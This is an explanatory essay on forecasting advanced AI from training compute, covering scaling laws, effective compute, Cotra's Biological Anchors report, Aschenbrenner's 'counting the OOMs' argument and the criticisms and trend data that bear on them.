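# Forecasting advanced AI from computing power: Biological Anchors, "counting the OOMs" and Epoch AI's trend data

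## How a forecast from computing power works

Compute-based forecasts estimate when advanced AI will arrive based on the computing power needed to train it. A forecaster guesses how much computation the training would take, looks up how much the largest training runs use today and how quickly that amount is growing, and calculates the year in which training runs will be large enough. The target is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the cognitive work of human experts, or transformative AI, which would have an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The best-known forecasts are Biological Anchors, a report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, and "counting the OOMs", a 2024 argument by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Much of the data in the current debate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends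 in computing power and algorithms.

Computing power, or compute, appeals to forecasters partly because they can count it. Data and algorithms have no standard unit, as Epoch AI pointed out in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report. A more important reason, according to the summary, is that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on.

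### Training compute

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. This process consists of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

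Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a rule of thumb for that total. To process one token, the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, so another 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

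training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Chinchilla, for example, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a passage. This was a small share of the total in the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied, but it grows with the length of the passage.

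With numbers this large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that describes how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and training compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss, the error in predicting text. When they allocated compute as efficiently as they could, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Doubling the parameters alone, with plenty of data, cut it by about 5%. These gains are small, but the trend held over more than six orders of magnitude without visibly flattening. The team noted that the curve must flatten eventually, since the loss cannot reach zero.

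Part of the recipe turned out to be wrong. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's fit recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

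L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the minimum loss any model can reach, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Chinchilla, the model trained as a test, used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

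Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the large gap between their results and Kaplan's to Kaplan's training schedule, which was the same for every run and so made training on less data look worse than it was. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point to tuning more generally. They found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Their own extrapolation, from models of at most 34 million parameters to one of 268 million, was much shorter than those in forecasts of AGI.

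The bigger gap for forecasting, though, is that a scaling law predicts a model's error on text, called the loss, and not whether the model can do an engineer's job. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores rose smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or stayed flat and then jumped. The jumps are a particular problem because forecasters can't predict them from the results of small models.

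Loss is still a useful guide to ability. Models that reach the same loss after training on the same data tend to have the same abilities, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 paper. So a forecaster can be fairly confident that a lower loss means a more capable model, but still have little idea what loss a model needs to do a particular job.

### Effective compute

Chinchilla also shows why a forecast can't rely on raw FLOP alone. It outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute because its developers used that compute more efficiently. Forecasters call such gains algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as methods and data improve. They account for it by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. If a developer trains a model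 with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need only a hundredth of the compute that the base year's methods needed, the effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. In OOMs, the multiplication becomes addition, 25 + 2 = 27.

Counting algorithmic progress as a multiplier on computing power assumes that each improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a counterexample. It compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Because the gain depends on scale, some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be a few old ideas having a larger effect as computing power grows. The post also suggests that better data accounts for most of the measured gains, which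 would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for them.

### The calculation

Once everything is in effective compute, the forecast is one line of arithmetic, which the blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls "simple division":

years to arrival = (OOMs required − OOMs available) ÷ OOMs gained per year

The yearly gain in effective compute is the sum of the gains from more training compute and from more efficient methods, measured in OOMs. If training compute doubles every year (0.3 OOM) and methods become 1.6 times as efficient (0.2 OOM), effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year.

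To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ effective FLOP and AGI needs 10³⁵, a gap of 10 OOMs. The table shows how many years AGI would take to arrive for that gap and for gaps of 9 and 11 OOMs.

| Gap to close | At 0.5 OOM a year | At 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 OOMs | 18 years | 9 years |
| 10 OOMs | 20 years | 10 years |
| 11 OOMs | 22 years | 11 years |

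A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one or two years, while a twofold error in the yearly gain, measured in OOMs, moves it by a decade. According to Alexander, Cotra's forecast had roughly this second error. It assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 OOM), but later measurements put the figure at 10.7-fold (1.03 OOM). A gap of 10 OOMs would take 18 years to close at the first rate and just under 10 at the second.

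The size of the requirement still matters, because the uncertainty about it can be much wider than one OOM. If compute grows by half an OOM a year, an error of one OOM shifts the forecast by only two years. But the typical values of Cotra's brain-based estimates run from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 13 OOMs, which is 26 years of growth at that rate.

### Three assumptions

The division gives a date whatever numbers go into it. For the date to mean anything, three things have to hold:

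- Capability depends on effective compute.
- Forecasters can locate the amount required.
- Growth continues at a known rate.

Scaling laws relate compute to a model's loss but not directly to its abilities, for the reasons above. A count of training compute can also miss some gains, such as those from letting a finished model reason in steps or use tools, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling".

The computing power needed to train advanced AI is harder to estimate, because no one has built it yet. Cotra used the brain as a stand-in. More recently, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project based the requirement on test results instead. It extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, then guessed what length would correspond to automating all of an AI company's coding.

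AI Futures Project expects that growth may slow as developers reach limits on chips, energy and investment. Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. A forecaster who divides by a constant growth rate assumes that neither effect will matter much before the predicted date.

### Forecasts from the speed of the brain

The method is much older than language models. Forecasters first used it to estimate when a computer that matched the brain's processing speed, in operations per second, would be affordable.

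In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes how his own estimates changed. In 1974 he put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but no such programme followed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he raised it again, to 10¹⁴, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

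The last of these estimates starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose function engineers had already copied in robot vision. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions per second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its equivalent at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a check, he rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about a thirtieth of that speed. He thought it plausible that a human brain applies its computing power to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency.

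Moravec's dates slipped by more than four decades, mainly because he assumed a smaller budget for the computer. Between 1974 and the late 1990s, his estimate of the brain's speed rose by 2 OOMs, while the price he assumed fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, more than 6 OOMs. The choice of budget also explains why summaries of his views disagree. AI Futures Project dates his 1988 prediction to 2010, and *Mind Children* predicted that the hardware would arrive before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer.

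The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. His estimate of the brain's speed is 200 times Moravec's, yet his date is a few years earlier because he assumed faster growth in computing. Kurzweil remarked that errors of whole orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. By his figures, an error of a factor of 100 would shift it by about six years. He also called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software later, writing in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that it would be largely mastered by 2029.

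By 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had been predicting for a decade that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. His blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) kept 2025 as the most likely year, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. The main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms, and he based his view on progress in neuroscience and machine learning. His forecast has changed little since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives a 50% chance of an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do by 2028, with the full range of human cognition three to six years later.

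AI Futures Project thinks these early forecasts hold up surprisingly well compared with what most of the forecasters' contemporaries would have said. That seems fair, but the forecasts support the brain comparison less than they appear to, since Kurzweil and Legg both treated software as a separate problem whose solution could not be dated from the hardware trend. All three were also asking how fast a machine must be to run a mind. The computation needed to train one is a different and much larger quantity, which Cotra set out to estimate in 2020.

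## The Biological Anchors report of 2020

Cotra wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She estimated when transformative AI will arrive by asking in what year a developer could afford the computation to train it. Epoch AI describes the answer as a "soft upper bound" on the date, because training one giant network is an unusually brute-force method and someone may find a cheaper one. Cotra posted the draft in September 2020 and warned in the post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

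### From the brain to a training run

Cotra started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed, with a central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is ten times Moravec's last figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. She then assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial networks use their computation less efficiently, as Holden Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Running such a model would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-like thought.

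To go from an estimate of the computing power needed to run a model to an estimate for training one, Cotra needed something in nature that corresponds to training. She found no single answer, so she used six, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

The lifetime anchor bases the training requirement on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. By the age of 32 a person has lived about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of brain speed, the brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra set the median requirement much higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP, because engineers' devices are usually less efficient than nature's, and because a low figure would have implied that existing systems such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had a substantial chance of already being transformative.

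At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 OOMs more than Google used to train PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022.

Most of the weight, 65%, went to three neural network anchors. These use the brain only to set the size of the model, and take the rest from machine learning:

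training compute ≈ FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. Horizon length is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model. Feedback on predicting the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a research project might take months. Cotra's median for the number of data points was 22 trillion. With a horizon of one second, training would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days, it would take 2 × 10³⁵. Cotra let the horizon range from one second to a billion seconds and called it the largest uncertainty in the report.

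The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, under a billion. It assumes a training process like evolution, in which each trial takes years because a genome can be judged only over a lifetime. Cotra gave this anchor less weight because successful AI systems looked nothing like genomes.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
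|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above far too low | – | 10% |

The medians are rough. Elsewhere in the report Cotra rounds the short-horizon figure to 10³¹ and the long-horizon one to 10³⁸.

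The nematodes have drawn much ridicule. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Scott Alexander's retrospective, treats them as a warning about the whole project, arguing that what individual worms computed has no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. That supports the forecast, but it also means that most of the anchors had little effect on it.

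Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a computer chip's energy use with the brain's. In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. They would have given much the same penalty 20 years earlier or later. This matters because the forecast starts from the 2020 estimate and lowers the computing requirement each year.

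### What a developer could afford

Cotra expected spending on training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by 6 OOMs. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, with room for 2 to 5 OOMs of improvement by 2100.

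Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.3 to 2.6 a year after 2025, or roughly 0.4 OOM a year. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near term, because regulation or other bottlenecks might delay transformative AI, and too low for the far future, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then.

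In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI developers could quickly build the rest. If humans needed ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would need one. She also decided that the first such systems would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible.

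Chinchilla, by contrast, pushed the forecast date later. Cotra had followed Kaplan and colleagues in assuming that the data a model needs grows as its parameter count to the power 0.8, and under the newer scaling law a brain-sized model needed more data. A reader objected that a discovery that makes training more efficient should bring the date forward. I think the delay comes from the anchor, which sets the model's size by the brain, so training it "properly" takes more data even if a smaller model would do the job.

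### Three criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method outright in 2021. He expected a paradigm change that would make the calculation irrelevant and that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, researchers would probably find a better approach first.

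The underlying disagreement is about when rough guesses can produce a useful estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* frames it in terms of Fermi estimates, in which you multiply several rough guesses and hope that the errors partly cancel. Five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically give an answer wrong by a factor of four or five. But this works only if every guess is roughly right, and averaging doesn't help if the person guessing doesn't understand the process being forecast.

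Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's argument didn't depend on deep learning being the method that succeeds, and that her report allowed for changes of paradigm. He made a broader defence in a post on his blog, Cold Takes, titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that if even a crude and expensive approach becomes affordable this century, transformative AI this century is likely, whichever approach developers end up using.

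Reading the report as an upper bound on the arrival date is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is centuries away. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, because he expected an earlier date than Cotra's, which is compatible with such a bound. This reading also means abandoning the median, which is the part of the report that people quoted. Karnofsky himself suspected that the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early.

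The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model was mostly Moore's law repackaged. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and Nostalgebraist's objection was that if computation keeps getting cheaper, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, and that if computation does keep getting cheaper, the model is still useful for estimating when the required amount will become affordable.

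At Cotra's own rates, cheaper hardware accounts for about 3 of the roughly 10 OOMs gained between 2025 and 2050, so the median doesn't depend mainly on Moore's law. The later decades depend on it more, because spending would have reached its ceiling by then. Nostalgebraist made a better point in an aside, noting that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers and had said she spent less time on that forecast than on any other part of the model.

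Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident. Cotra used a wide range of values for the compute requirement, but fixed rates for falling prices and improving algorithms. The model therefore left out scenarios in which everything moved faster, which helps to explain the 8% chance before 2030.

In the model's defence, Cotra published it with adjustable inputs and invited people to change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, recalls entering his own values and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first, since the same method can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. I suspect both can be true, but a model whose forecast moves 20 years on reasonable inputs should have had a wider spread from the start. Of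 the three criticisms, Hobbhahn's has held up best.

### Why the date came out late

Cotra's main evidence was a single 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the network that had set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had a little supporting evidence, including software that solved a class of optimisation problems in half the time every 13 months over two decades.

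She then assumed a slower rate, because these were narrow problems with clear benchmarks and researchers could work directly on improving their scores. Nobody could do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet, and progress might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and that others might reasonably adjust in the opposite direction.

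According to Alexander, efficiency on frontier AI grew about threefold a year, compared with Cotra's estimate of 1.3-fold. He attributes the gap to the task the study measured. Matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already made the easy gains on it, while plenty remained at the frontier. But more of the error came from the study than from Cotra's caution. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, which is only a 1.7-fold gain a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had used the study's figure unchanged.

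A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suspects that social pressure had fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter points out that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander is unconvinced, because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind she could have used. The commenter replies that her 2022 post lists several other ways to shorten the forecast, so she did have other choices. Outsiders can't determine whether social pressure influenced her, but her use of Hernandez and Brown's study is enough to explain the error.

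The best evidence of how much the error shifted the forecast comes from a successor model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework to include AI that speeds up AI research, and his model put full automation of the economy in the early 2040s. John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's data and got about 2030. Alexander takes this as confirmation that the framework was sound and the growth rates were wrong.

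The two give different figures for those rates:

| | Forecast growth in effective compute | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Crox (2025) | 2.5 times a year | 12 times a year |
| Alexander (2026) | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

The measured figures differ because Crox and Alexander use different estimates of growth in physical compute. Both multiply that growth by a threefold gain from algorithms. Crox uses Epoch AI's overall estimate for compute, four to five times a year, while Alexander multiplies separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs, and gets 3.6.

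Alexander later uses the same 3.6 as the growth Cotra and Davidson had expected, including algorithmic progress, which looks like a slip. Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.5, the same as Crox's figure for Davidson, so the miss was worse than Alexander's comparison suggests. A gap of 10 OOMs takes 25 years to close at 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with 18 years at 3.6-fold.

The corrected figure also changes how much of the error comes from algorithmic progress. Alexander attributes nearly all of it to algorithms and says that Cotra was close on spending and prices. But her rates after 2025 imply that physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year, while the measured rate is 3.6-fold. Counted in OOMs, that difference accounts for a little over 40% of the shortfall, which is less than the share from algorithms but still large.

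Correcting the growth rates moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the amount of compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He got the lower figure by guessing that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and working upwards from there, though he concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. The two changes together gave late 2028. His forecast of 2030 is an average over scenarios, some of which have growth slowing down. His aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has not come about.

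About half of the correction comes from measured trends, and the other half from a new guess about how much compute advanced AI needs. That guess matters because Crox bases it on what existing AI can do instead of on the brain.

Alexander also checks the anchors against newer evidence, but I think he misreads it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, which had reached several hours by early 2026. Alexander concludes that the short-horizon anchor, with its horizon of seconds, is "ruled out". But Cotra's horizon length describes how long a model waits for feedback in training, not how long a job it can do afterwards. Karnofsky pointed out in 2021 that a model that has only learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. If models trained largely on short-horizon prediction can now work for hours,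 that counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

### Have reasoning models changed the paradigm?

Alexander also thinks the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not happened. He sees one break in the trends since Cotra's report, around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Cotra's model had no variable for test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer, but Alexander thinks its effect is too small to matter on a scale of a dozen OOMs.

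*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this is exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky was talking about. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4, and progress still sped up. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly judges that GPT-5 probably doesn't rest on a much better pretrained model, which suggests that OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning.

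A commenter on the reply agrees with Cotra, arguing that test-time compute gave about two years of progress almost for free but soon costs more than hiring people. The commenter also argues that reinforcement learning is so much less efficient than pretraining that the easy gains won't last.

Whether Alexander is right depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. Reasoning models are still large neural networks, trained first on text, and compute still limits them. Nothing has made the calculation irrelevant in the way Yudkowsky predicted. But the claim "too small to matter" is harder to defend. If the commenter's estimate of two years is roughly right, then at the measured growth rate the gain was about 2 OOMs of effective compute, which is all the algorithmic progress that Cotra allowed for in her short-horizon anchor over the rest of the century.

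## Aschenbrenner's "counting the OOMs" of 2024

Cotra's model had no variable for the gains a trained model makes by reasoning before it answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner put such gains in a separate category in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted how far effective compute had risen between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, and expected it to rise about as far again by the end of 2027. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, his working test for AGI.

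He described the first jump by comparing the models to children of increasing age. GPT-2 (2019) could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five, like a preschooler. GPT-3 (2020) could tell longer stories and do very basic arithmetic, like a child in elementary school. GPT-4 (2023) wrote useful code and beat most high-school students on their exams, so he called it a smart high-schooler.

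### The sum

Aschenbrenner took his training compute figures from Epoch AI, which estimated about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. He put the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs.

Algorithmic progress was harder to measure because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Image classifiers had become about 0.5 OOM more efficient each year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four years at that rate gives 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner allowed for as little as 1 OOM, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and GPT-4 may have finished training in 2022, which left only about two years of new methods.

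Aschenbrenner thought compute was very likely to grow by another 2 OOMs by the end of 2027. That would take a cluster (a set of chips linked together for training) costing tens of billions of dollars. A cluster costing $100 billion or more could bring the increase to 3 OOMs.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic progress | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
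| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling (not in the total) | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is consistent with two trends of 0.5 OOM a year, because nearly five years separate GPT-4's release in March 2023 from the end of 2027. The "four years" he mentions would give only 4 OOMs. The width of the range is a bigger problem, because at 3 OOMs the second jump would be only half to two-thirds as large as the first.

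Aschenbrenner, who had four more years of data, estimated growth rates much more accurately than Cotra. Her rates implied that after 2025 effective compute would grow by about 0.4 OOM a year. His estimate of 1 OOM a year is very close to the 1.03 that Scott Alexander later calculated.

### A jump in place of an anchor

Aschenbrenner never estimated independently how much compute AGI needs. Where Cotra had six anchors, he had a comparison with the last jump.

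Aschenbrenner's forecast still implies an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do a researcher's work. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5 more OOMs make 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of 2022. Cotra's estimates assume the methods of 2020, which would require about 1 OOM more at his rate of algorithmic progress. The result, roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, falls between her lifetime anchor (10²⁸) and her short-horizon anchor (10³²). But it rests only on the judgement that repeating the jump from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a high-schooler, will produce a model comparable to a researcher.

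An addendum to the chapter contains a different argument, which doesn't assume that AGI needs a particular number of OOMs. Aschenbrenner had once thought it suspicious to single out this decade for the arrival of AGI. He changed his mind because he thought people should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI needs, and he expected developers to gain more than 10 OOMs this decade, far more than in later ones. To take an invented example, if the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 OOMs, a decade that covers 10 of them has a 50% chance of reaching it.

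This argument is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It implies that the late 2020s are the most likely time for AGI to arrive, but not that AGI will probably arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date.

His argument also depends on growth in compute slowing after the current boom. Developers can go from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 billion or $1 trillion only once, because after that their budgets can grow little faster than the economy. In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he calculated that the largest cluster of 2030 would cost over $1 trillion and use more than 20% of US electricity production. Chip designers will also have made most of the gains from specialising their chips for AI. He therefore wrote that if AGI doesn't arrive within five to ten years, it "might be a long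 way out". If AGI needs a few OOMs more compute than he expected, it would arrive a few years later if the boom were still under way, but could take decades longer if the boom had ended.

### Unhobbling

Unhobbling covers the gains from letting a trained model use abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner compares earlier language models to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Developers then had models write out their steps, a technique called chain of thought. He thought this could be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems. On METR's tests of AI agents, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time as a raw model, 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% after more training and with better tools.

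Aschenbrenner expected much larger gains from longer reasoning. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens, about 4 OOMs more, would correspond to months of work. In a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models traded the two at a similar rate, he wrote, 4 OOMs of reasoning might be worth 3 OOMs of training compute, equal to his low estimate for the next jump.

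That shows how much Aschenbrenner left out of the count by treating unhobbling separately. He did so because its gains are hard to express in OOMs. Chain of thought, for example, can help greatly with a maths problem but hardly at all with recalling a fact, so no single multiplier describes its effect.

Leaving unhobbling out of the total avoids the most obvious double counting, but the boundary between unhobbling and algorithmic progress is blurred. For example, Aschenbrenner counts a model's ability to take in longer documents as unhobbling but also calls it a large gain in compute efficiency. He also uses one set of competition maths problems to illustrate both, with the falling price of a 50% score as an example of algorithmic progress and GPT-4's rise from about 50% to 72% after release as an example of unhobbling. Neither figure enters his sum directly, but anyone who adds a number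 for unhobbling to the other two trends will probably count some improvements twice.

### Whether equal OOMs bring equal gains

Even with a correct count of OOMs, predicting a second jump as large as the first requires a way to compare the sizes of jumps in ability. Thermometers allow this for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. No such scale exists for AI, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026). If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say the first is 50% better.

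School ages are a cruder measure than test scores. They put three models in the right order, but they don't show that the gap between preschool and high school is as large as the one between high school and a research lab.

More careful measures have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% then counts as one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis points out that other curves fit the data just as well and would give different intervals. The same progress also looks very different when measured by METR's task lengths. If ability were proportional to task length, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, 4.6, would exceed all the progress before it.

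Aschenbrenner calls his school comparison "highly imperfect" and relies on benchmarks to support it. He says scores on practical tasks also rise steadily with compute, and that seeing this is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". But choosing the graph on which progress looks straight amounts to choosing the units in which progress is measured. Lourie, Hu and Cho later found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, which also counts against his claim.

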